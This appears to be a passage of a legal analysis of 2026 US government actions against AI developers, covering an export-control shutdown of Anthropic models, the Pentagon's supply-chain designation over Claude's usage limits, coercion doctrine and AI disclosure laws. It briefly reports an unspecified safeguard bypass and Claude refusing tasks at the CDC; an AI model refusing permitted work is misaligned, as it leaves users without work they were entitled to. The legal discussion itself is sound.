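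The risk of a mistake favours Anthropic more clearly. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the order followed a report from Amazon, whose chief executive passed it to the Treasury secretary. Amazon both competes with Anthropic and invests in it, and Rasser writes that it is unclear whether any third party had checked the findings. The two sides disagreed about whether the bypass mattered, which engineers can test. Eldridge knew why the agency thought he had recovered, but Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so it could not answer point by point.

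With a copy of the Amazon report, including the prompts that got past the safeguards, Anthropic could have repeated the test and reported its results the same night. An oral hearing would have added little.

The government's interest was in stopping possible cyberattacks quickly, and holding a hearing first would have left the models online until it ended. The Supreme Court has long accepted the need for speed as a reason to act before a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), it let the city seize spoiled food without a prior hearing because the owner could sue afterwards. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow the same for a model that poses an imminent danger, provided the government has evidence of an impending emergency.

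Officials can also argue that Anthropic had some warning. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that one official told Politico that officials had begged the company for hours to cooperate. Such conversations carry some weight under *Mathews*, but less if Anthropic never saw the evidence.

On balance, the three factors support the government's decision to act on 12 June without a hearing, but not its failure to explain that decision. Sending the evidence to the developer would have placed almost no burden on the government and would have helped the developer repair the model. The factors also favoured the government less each day as the developer's losses grew.

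### What the government must disclose and what it may withhold

The D.C. Circuit applied the *Mathews* test to Ralls. CFIUS had let the company present evidence in its favour, but the court held that this was not enough because Ralls did not know what it had to rebut. The court required the government to tell an affected company about the planned action, give it the unclassified evidence behind the decision and let it respond before the president issued his order. The government owed this even if the company was unlikely to change anyone's mind.

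The court did not require the government to disclose classified evidence or the president to reveal his thinking on sensitive security questions, according to the headnotes in the copy of the ruling published by the law firm Steptoe (2014). When the case returned to the trial court, officials could also argue that executive privilege protected some of the unclassified material.

The judges reviewed only the procedure and would not have questioned the president's view that the purchase threatened national security. So a developer that wins on the same ground could still lose the model after seeing the evidence and responding to it.

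*Ralls* binds the court where Legion filed its suit, but its disclosure rule concerned the president's final order, issued after weeks of review. The June letter looks more like the temporary order that CFIUS had issued while it investigated. The appeals court did not decide whether that temporary order denied due process, and Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments, et al* (2014) records that the court left the remaining claims to the trial judge. The government could therefore argue that *Ralls* does not cover the first days of an emergency. That argument would be harder to extend to an order that, like Lutnick's, applied "until further notice".

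### What export law removes from the courts

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a company can normally ask a judge to set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious", which forces the agency to show that it considered the evidence and gave a sensible explanation. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code removes that option for most export controls. Except in certain matters concerning penalties, it exempts the Commerce Department's work under the Export Control Reform Act from the APA's rules on public comment, formal hearings and judicial review.

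Congress had already made the same choice in the 1979 export statute, which the National Academies described as the only major statute of its kind that exempted the department from this review.

Legion's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act was therefore its most vulnerable. Legion could have argued that an order the export statute does not authorize is not a function "exercised under" that statute, so the exemption does not apply. A judge would probably resist that reading, because anyone who alleged a legal error could then escape the exemption.

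Constitutional claims survive much more easily. The statute behind CFIUS bars judicial review of such decisions, but the D.C. Circuit still heard Ralls's due-process claim because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to block constitutional claims too. Section 4821 is narrower than that bar, since it lists parts of one statute and does not mention the Constitution.

A company can still claim that officials acted beyond their authority, but such claims are hard to win. In *Federal Express v. Department of Commerce* (2022), FedEx argued that the department exceeded its authority by holding it liable for unknowingly helping customers break export rules. The D.C. Circuit considered the claim but rejected it because FedEx had not shown that the department had plainly exceeded its powers.

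That standard matters for the dispute over whether a prompt and a reply amount to an export. In an ordinary case, courts would now give little weight to Commerce's expertise. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the courts' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A judge may still give weight to a careful and consistent reading, but Commerce's June 2026 reading contradicted its own advisory opinions.

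*Loper Bright*, however, rested on provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act that section 4821 makes inapplicable. If judges instead require proof that Commerce plainly exceeded its power, Commerce may only need to show that its reading was arguable, and a company could lose even if it had the better interpretation of "export".

Short orders are also hard to challenge, because courts usually drop a case once the government withdraws the order. But in *Ralls*, the D.C. Circuit let a challenge to a temporary CFIUS order continue. It held that the order's 57 days were too short to take a case through the Supreme Court, and that the committee might well do the same to Ralls again. An 18-day order leaves even less time to litigate, and Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement on Anthropic.

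### When is a rule too vague?

Due process also requires rules that people can understand. A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves officials free to decide case by case whom to punish. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against two broadcasters because the regulator had not warned them that a passing swearword or a brief glimpse of nudity would break its rules.

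Suppose a statute fines any developer that releases a model with a "dangerous capability" but does not define the term. A developer's model can find flaws in hospital software when an engineer gives it the source code. That ability could help the hospital repair its systems or help a criminal attack them. One official might call it dangerous, while another might apply the term only to a model that could break into the hospital's network without help. The developer cannot tell beforehand which reading will prevail, and an official who dislikes the company can choose the stricter one.

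Congress could instead forbid the release of a model that breaks into a specified test network, without human help, in at least 5 of 20 attempts. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and developers might train models to score just below it. But they would know what to test, and a judge could check the result.

Courts may tolerate some vagueness in a statute. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a licensing rule for shops that sold items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It reasoned that economic regulation can be less precise than criminal law or rules that restrict speech, because businesses can study the rules that affect them and ask officials to clarify them. A developer would therefore have a stronger vagueness claim if it could show that the statute limited speech or carried prison terms.

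The June order named two models and forbade any foreign person to access them without a licence, so it was not vague in this sense. But the next developer could not tell what had triggered it. The Atlantic Council's article recommends that Commerce publish the capabilities that lead to review, the line between a repairable bug and an emergency, the notice period and the way to appeal. It says some technical details may have to stay classified, but the criteria should be public. A secret benchmark, such as the one the National Security Agency uses to select models for voluntary testing, may be precise and still give developers no warning. That does little harm while testing is voluntary, but it would raise a serious due-process problem if officials used the benchmark to block a release.

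### Has Congress authorised it?

An order that no statute authorizes is unlawful even if the procedure was fair. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered a federal plan to push electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. The environmental agency relied on its authority to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. Applying the major questions doctrine, the Court held that such an important change required "clear congressional authorization", which the agency lacked.

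Mark and Scher are certain that the major questions doctrine would apply to a general licensing system for AI, an industry that attracted more than $100 billion of private investment in 2024. Legion also raised the doctrine against the June order. Rasser considers this Legion's most consequential argument and describes the doctrine as central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against the administration's emergency tariffs.

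The government could reply that it restricted two models from one company, and that Congress wrote the export statute to keep dangerous technology from foreign adversaries. That argument would be strong in defense of an order against sending a model's weights to China. It would be weaker in defense of a power to switch off any online model worldwide, which would affect most of the industry's customers. The doctrine might also ease the burden that *Federal Express* places on challengers, since it requires the government to point to clear authority. How the two rules fit together is uncertain.

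The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used for its 2023 order on AI, would be hard to use instead. It lets the president give defence orders priority and secure scarce supplies. Mark and Scher think it might support a duty to report large training runs, but find little in it that would let officials stop a release. Nobody challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it, so no judge has ruled on the point.

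Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a process. He notes that, days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a similar system, with an outside assessment of the risks and protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

### Acting first and explaining soon afterwards

Officials have good reasons to act quickly and quietly. A model that can break into networks may do damage every hour it stays online, and announcing how someone bypassed its safeguards would teach others to do it. The officials' information may come from spies or from a company that expects confidentiality. Secrecy is also normal for "is informed" letters like the one Commerce sent. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department does not publish these letters and often uses them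 as a first step towards public rules.

These reasons are a much stronger case for withholding the details from the public than from the developer, because Anthropic already knew how its safeguards worked and was the only company that could repair them.

Letting officials act first and reviewing their decision promptly afterwards can meet most of the need for speed. Rasser proposes a statutory agency that would check a serious claim within 72 hours and could then issue a temporary order. An independent tester would have to confirm the finding, and the agency would have to give a written decision within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline, and a court could review the result. Remedies would range from a patch to a shutdown, so officials could respond to some problems without switching a model off.

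Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough, even though developers test their own models for months, because the agency would only be checking one claim against tests it had already run before release. That is reasonable for a bypass that engineers can repeat, but less so for a model that behaves dangerously only occasionally. Meeting the deadline would also require more people. According to Rasser, the government's testing centre has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, though it has completed more than 40 evaluations.

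The Atlantic Council's proposal would require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before the order and a report to Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The written finding would have made the most difference in June, because Anthropic could have contested it. The 30-day limits in both proposals would have made little difference, because the shutdown ended after 18 days.

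In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a suspension of about that length. New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Court allowed the state to suspend him without a prior hearing, because the test gave it good grounds and racing depends on public trust. But it held that the state had denied him due process by failing to guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards. The law set no date for the hearing and gave the racing board up to 30 days after the hearing to decide, by which time he would have served the whole suspension. An emergency AI law that gave officials 30 days to justify their action could fail for the same reason, unless the developer could see the unclassified evidence and put its case to a neutral official within the first few days.

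## Can safety powers be used to punish or pressure a developer?

An official who has the power to restrict a model still violates the First Amendment if he uses that power to retaliate against the developer for its speech, even if he gives the developer a fair hearing. Officials can also violate the First Amendment through coercion, without issuing any order, by threatening a company until it suppresses speech that they could not lawfully ban. A developer can claim retaliation whether or not a model counts as speech, because the speech that angered the officials may be an essay or a newspaper interview.

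### Proving the motive

In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), an Ohio school board declined to rehire a teacher because he had told a radio station about a dress code for teachers and had made obscene gestures at pupils. The Supreme Court treated the call to the station as protected speech and held that the teacher had to show it was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The board could still win by proving that it would not have rehired him anyway.

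The Court extended this protection to government contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), after a Kansas county ended its contract with a rubbish collector who had criticised it. In such cases, judges weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interests as a customer.

In the Ninth Circuit, a plaintiff must prove that it engaged in protected activity, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing, and that the activity was a substantial motive for the response. The government then has to show that it would have done the same without that motive, not just that it could lawfully have done so.

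### Persuasion and threats

The leading coercion case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission wrote to a book distributor that it had found some books and magazines objectionable for readers under 18. It thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited the distributor afterwards to ask what he had done in response. The distributor withdrew the publications, and four publishers sued. The commission said it had only given advice, but the Supreme Court ruled against it because people do not lightly ignore officials' "thinly veiled threats" to prosecute.

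In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook some breaches of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this conduct, if proven, violated the First Amendment. Vullo could criticise the NRA and punish real breaches of insurance law, but she could not use her enforcement powers to suppress the group's advocacy.

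To tell persuasion from a threat, the Court considered Vullo's words and tone, her power over Lloyd's, whether Lloyd's took her words as a threat, and whether she had mentioned consequences for refusing. No single factor decides a case. Even a polite suggestion may be a threat if it comes from a company's regulator, though an official with no power over the company can urge it forcefully.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

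American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

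Both sides argued their case in the press. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, based on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who is also vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

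Hegseth had used two statutes, each of which had to be challenged in a different court. Anthropic filed both challenges on 9 March, one in a trial court in San Francisco and the other in the D.C. Circuit.

### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. She wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on its retaliation and due-process claims and on most of its statutory claims.

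Lin found that Amodei's public statements about the military use of AI were protected speech on a matter of public concern. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter an ordinary speaker. She relied on the officials' own writing as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

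The government replied that the dispute was about a contract, not speech. It pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being penalised, and that officials acted only when the company refused the contract term. It also argued that officials would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly, and that they kept negotiating after its public statements.

Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic had worked under similar restrictions for two years while the government praised it and gave it a high security clearance, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The government later claimed that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, and Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have spared the company. That inference is doubtful, because Hegseth had offered to let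 Anthropic avoid the designation by accepting the terms.

Lin's argument about the scale of the measures is stronger. A customer can drop a supplier, but only a government can forbid other companies to do unrelated business with that supplier. She therefore refused to apply the more lenient test from *Umbehr*, and held that the government would have lost under that test too. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings.

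The government also failed to support its technical case for the designation. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behaviour, during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new version before use. The government offered no evidence against this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

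A hearing could have cleared up this misunderstanding before the designation, and Lin held that due process required one. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, a person has a protected liberty interest when the government damages his reputation and also takes away a legal right, in this case the right to compete for federal work. The company therefore did not need to prove that the government had taken its property. An emergency could have justified acting first, but the government had not shown one.

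The statute before Lin, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She held that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. MeriTalk reported that her order permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

### The ruling in Washington

The government's best argument is about who controls a weapon, since no commander would want to depend on a supplier's answer during a battle. Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of Anthropic's bans. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, and government lawyers cited Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

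Anthropic responded that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model and that the company had worked to fix the problem. Amodei had also confirmed that he had no objection to the military operation. But whoever trains a model decides what it will refuse to do. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology can endanger an operation even if the supplier intends no sabotage.

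That court had refused in April to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled for the government, two to one.

The D.C. Circuit interpreted a different statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Anthropic's motive did not matter under this reading, and Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" (quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit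 Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic*, 2026).

By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with the military version after installation. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

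MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. The majority also found no due process violation, because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic what it was doing and why, and had let Anthropic contest the decision.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the statute as a defence against threats such as foreign sabotage. She objected that a contractor must now accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being labelled a security threat. Her concern is reasonable, since every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulation, the definition could cover almost any model with safeguards. The secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that milder measures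 are not reasonably available, but the D.C. Circuit accepted his judgment on both points.

The two rulings are partly compatible. Anthropic's refusal of the contract term explains why the Pentagon would remove Claude from its own systems and its contractors' military work, which the D.C. Circuit upheld, but it does not explain a ban on unrelated business or an order to civilian agencies. The judges disagreed, however, about the motive for the designations themselves, though they were looking at a single dispute. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit because he demanded a contract term, not silence, while Michael's memo supports Lin because it treats public criticism as evidence of danger.

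On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was pending in mid-November. The designation under section 4713 remains in force. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction, but at both sides' request the Ninth Circuit paused that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* reported no further action in the California case after the permanent injunction.

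### Is testing under the executive order voluntary?

*Bantam Books* and *Vullo* forbid officials to use threats to suppress protected speech. They do not forbid other official threats, so a health inspector may still tell a restaurant to clean its kitchen or lose its licence. A developer would therefore have to show both that officials threatened it and that their demand restricted speech.

Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, but it contains no threat. It disclaims any mandatory licensing, and the National Security Agency, which selects the models, doesn't regulate AI companies. The invitation also restricts little speech if the developer can release the model on its chosen date regardless of what the testers find.

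Officials' later statements and actions make the order look less voluntary. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. Michael later mentioned export controls in a warning to companies that do not "cooperate." A developer could also reasonably feel threatened because of what happened to Anthropic in February. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

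A court would still ask what Michael meant by cooperation. If he meant repairing a dangerous flaw, he was describing ordinary enforcement. If he meant joining a programme that the president had called voluntary, the remark would be good evidence of coercion. The developer would then have to show that the programme restricted speech, for example by delaying a release.

### A framework nobody outside can read

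The White House has not published the framework that contains the details of the testing. On 1 September Protect Democracy sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. The group wants the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews. It also asked for a preliminary injunction. Arthur Rothrock, whose company had sued over the June export controls, provided one of the supporting statements.

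The suit seeks documents and does not ask the court to stop the reviews. Protect Democracy claims that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products, but it cannot prove this without the framework. If the framework lets a developer refuse or leave without penalty, the coercion argument becomes much weaker. If it makes a release depend on the government's approval, the word "voluntary" would be misleading. The government may have good reasons to withhold test questions or details of software flaws, but those reasons hardly apply to a clause on what happens when a company declines.

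Secrecy also makes retaliation harder to detect. If a company criticises the government and then waits longer than its rivals for a review, it cannot tell whether officials are punishing it or following their usual timetable.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview fits the coercion cases better. The government reportedly approved customers one by one, at the request of the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to SAN, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick personally pressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to get other agencies' approval before even a limited launch. Altman told his staff he did not want to work this way in the long term.

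SAN reports no explicit threat, but *Bantam Books* does not require one. Lutnick controlled export powers and had used them against Anthropic only weeks earlier, so a judge could conclude that Altman understood the risk of refusing. But Altman's reluctance alone does not prove that he was afraid. OpenAI may have shared the government's concerns about hacking, or may have accepted a slow launch to gain some goodwill.

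The arrangement also controlled who could use the model, which restricted access much more directly than a test does. Courts have not settled whether users have a First Amendment right to receive a model's output. If users do have that right, the approvals resemble the Rhode Island commission's lists. The government could reply that its aim was to limit a hacking tool, not to control what anyone read or wrote. That reply would be weaker if officials had picked customers based on their politics, but no report suggests that they did.

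A rejected customer might be able to sue even though the officials dealt only with OpenAI. The publishers in *Bantam Books* and the NRA in *Vullo* both sued over pressure on someone else. But the evidence for the approvals is thin because SAN relies on a single report in *The Guardian*. A court would need the actual messages.

### Why a request is harder to challenge than an order

A judge can review the text of an order, but a request may have been made only in a phone call that the two sides remember differently. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a plaintiff must usually challenge a final action, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and that legal consequences follow, and a request has no legal consequences on its face. Lin did treat Hegseth's social media post as final, but Hegseth had used it to announce a ban that took effect immediately.

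Outsiders must also prove that the pressure caused their loss. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users sued federal officials for urging platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court overturned a preliminary injunction in their favour, holding that they lacked standing (the right to bring a claim) to seek it. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating, and the plaintiffs had not clearly linked particular removals to particular officials or shown that such pressure was likely to harm them again. A customer whom the government individually rejected for GPT-5.6 would have a clearer link, if OpenAI told him who made the decision.

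Even a plaintiff who proves a threat may not recover damages. Officials sued for damages have immunity unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. The Second Circuit held in 2025 that Vullo had this immunity, although the Supreme Court had allowed the claim against her to proceed the year before. A court can still order officials to stop, but a limited launch may be over before the court rules.

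The company under pressure is best placed to sue but often has good reasons not to. OpenAI kept a limited launch, whereas a formal order led Anthropic to shut down two models worldwide. A private request also spares a company a public finding that its product is dangerous, lets it negotiate, and keeps a software flaw secret while engineers fix it. Officials can make such a request within hours, without finding a statute that covers the problem.

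The public also gets some of these benefits, especially when a flaw needs a quick repair. But the arrangement harms customers and smaller rivals, who have no part in it. Officials could still act almost as quickly if they put each request in writing, with their reasons, an end date and a promise not to penalise a refusal. They would lose some leverage by making that promise, but a company cannot safely refuse without it.

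## Can developers be made to publish what they know about their models?

A legislature can order a developer to publish what it has learned about its model, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws of this kind. American courts usually uphold laws that require a company to state plain facts about its own product, but they are much more suspicious of laws that require it to give an opinion on a disputed subject. AI safety reports contain both facts and opinions of these kinds. A developer may also object that publication destroys a trade secret, which is an objection based on property rights rather than free speech.

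### Facts about one's own product

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court ruled for a New Hampshire man who had covered the motto "Live Free or Die" on his license plates because it offended his beliefs. A law that dictates what people must say normally faces strict scrutiny. Few requirements for food labels or drug warnings would survive that test, so courts review some commercial disclosure rules more leniently.

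The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device and promised that they would owe no legal fees if they lost. Ohio disciplined him for not mentioning that they might still owe court costs, and the Supreme Court upheld that discipline. The Court reasoned that commercial speech is valuable mainly because it informs customers, so an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding facts. A state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's aim and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

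The Court showed the limits of this test in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), known as *NIFLA*. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court ruled against California by five votes to four. It refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services, not the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. California also required unlicensed clinics to state in every advertisement, in as many as 13 languages, that they had no licence. The Court found this requirement unduly burdensome. It said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products.

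Lawyers still disagree about whether *Zauderer* applies when nobody has misled a customer. The AI company xAI says it does not, in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a Supreme Court case about drug prices. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), when it let a city require phone shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal guidelines for exposure to radio waves. If speech is commercial but *Zauderer* does not fit, courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about an electricity company's advertising.

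### When a report becomes an opinion

The social media company X challenged a California law that required large platforms to report twice a year to the attorney general on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that these reporting requirements probably violated the First Amendment. The court accepted that a platform's existing rules may be commercial speech. But it applied strict scrutiny to the duty to report on these categories, because a company that must explain how it treats "extremism" has to take a position on what extremism is.

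The same year, the court ruled on another California law, which required online businesses to report how any service that children were likely to use might harm them, and to plan how to reduce the harm. The trade association NetChoice had sued. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that the reporting duty probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies give an opinion on whether content might harm children and then pushed them to restrict that content. The judges contrasted this with a California privacy rule that only requires companies to publish the number of requests they receive.

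Courts can also reject a required statement that looks factual if experts dispute it. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit rejected a required cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. An international agency had classified glyphosate as a probable cause of cancer, but the US Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators disagreed.

The closest guide for AI is now *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a climate disclosure case in which a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California laws on 9 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), one law required companies with revenue above $1 billion to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. The other required companies with revenue above $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks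 from climate change.

The court let California require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. It blocked the requirement to report emissions by suppliers and customers, because that information concerned other people's conduct. It also held that the financial risk reports were probably unconstitutional, because they forced companies to make what National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) calls "subjective, forward-looking judgments" on a politically contested issue. The ruling was preliminary, and either side could still ask for a rehearing.

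Suppose a developer tests whether its model can break into a copy of a hospital's network. "The model succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts" is a factual statement, and a rival laboratory could repeat the test. "The model poses a low risk of catastrophe" is a forecast that depends on who will use the model, how well hospitals will defend themselves and what counts as low. A statement that the model crossed the developer's own danger threshold falls between the two, because it is factual once the threshold exists, but the developer had to decide where to set it.

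### California's training-data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) is the first AI disclosure law to get this treatment in an appeals court. It requires developers of generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and how and why the developer cleaned them.

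*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the disclosure duty in AB 2013 began on 1 January 2026 but covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones. It applies to anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, with no minimum company size and no general exemption for open-weight models. Some security, aviation and defence systems are exempt. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so the attorney general would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law.

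Developers do not have to publish the training data itself. OpenAI's summary groups its sources into broad classes, such as public material, data from partners, users and human trainers, and synthetic (computer-generated) data. An illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on her drawings could use the summary to decide where to start looking, but it does not list individual works.

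Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and now calls itself SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Its case had three parts:

- **Speech.** California was compelling xAI to speak, and doing so because of viewpoint. The company pointed to the law's legislative history, which mentioned identifying and reducing bias, and asked for strict scrutiny.
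- **Property.** The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without fair compensation. Datasets are valuable because rivals do not know what is in them, xAI argued, and California offered nothing in return for exposing them.
- **Vagueness.** The statute does not define "dataset" or "data point", and its list of topics is open-ended, so a developer cannot be sure that it has published enough.

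### The refusal of an injunction

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal trial court in central California, refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces much of his ruling on free speech. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI models. For example, someone who wants medical answers might reasonably ask whether a model was trained on medical data. He found nothing in the statute that let California censor a model because of its data. He also noted that the remark about biased data that xAI relied on came from a labour federation that supported the bill.

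Bernal was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He thought some consumers could probably learn something useful from the summaries, but he left open whether they would help much and whether the law required more than necessary. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its speech claim, but xAI had to show that it was likely to win.

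The other claims failed because they lacked detail. The twelve topics made "high-level summary" clear enough for now, and xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. On the property claim, Bernal accepted that datasets can be trade secrets. But xAI had described the AI industry in general terms and had not shown what was distinctive about its own data, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. xAI could still prove this later with better evidence.

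Mondaq adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without apparent trouble. Their compliance makes xAI's fears less plausible, but it doesn't settle the property claim, because a company may have a source of data that its rivals lack. The summary xAI itself has posted, which also names only broad groups of sources, hurts its case more.

The broad summaries are also a problem for California, because under intermediate scrutiny the state must show that the law directly advances its aim. A summary too general to help a competitor may not tell a customer much either. California's best evidence would be specific disclosures that matter to buyers even in summary form, such as whether a model was trained on personal information.

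### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Its main argument is that commercial speech means speech that proposes a sale, and that a company which would rather say nothing is proposing no sale. California answered in July that facts which help consumers choose between models are "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports.

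Outside groups filed briefs for the state. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit writing with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summaries to ingredient labels. xAI's lawyers had also compared training data to ingredients when they argued that it was secret. The group argues that a speaker's reluctance cannot decide the matter, since tobacco companies do not want to advertise health risks either. It also argues that Bernal should have used *Zauderer*, and it is right under Ninth Circuit law, because *CTIA* rejected limiting *Zauderer* to misleading advertising.

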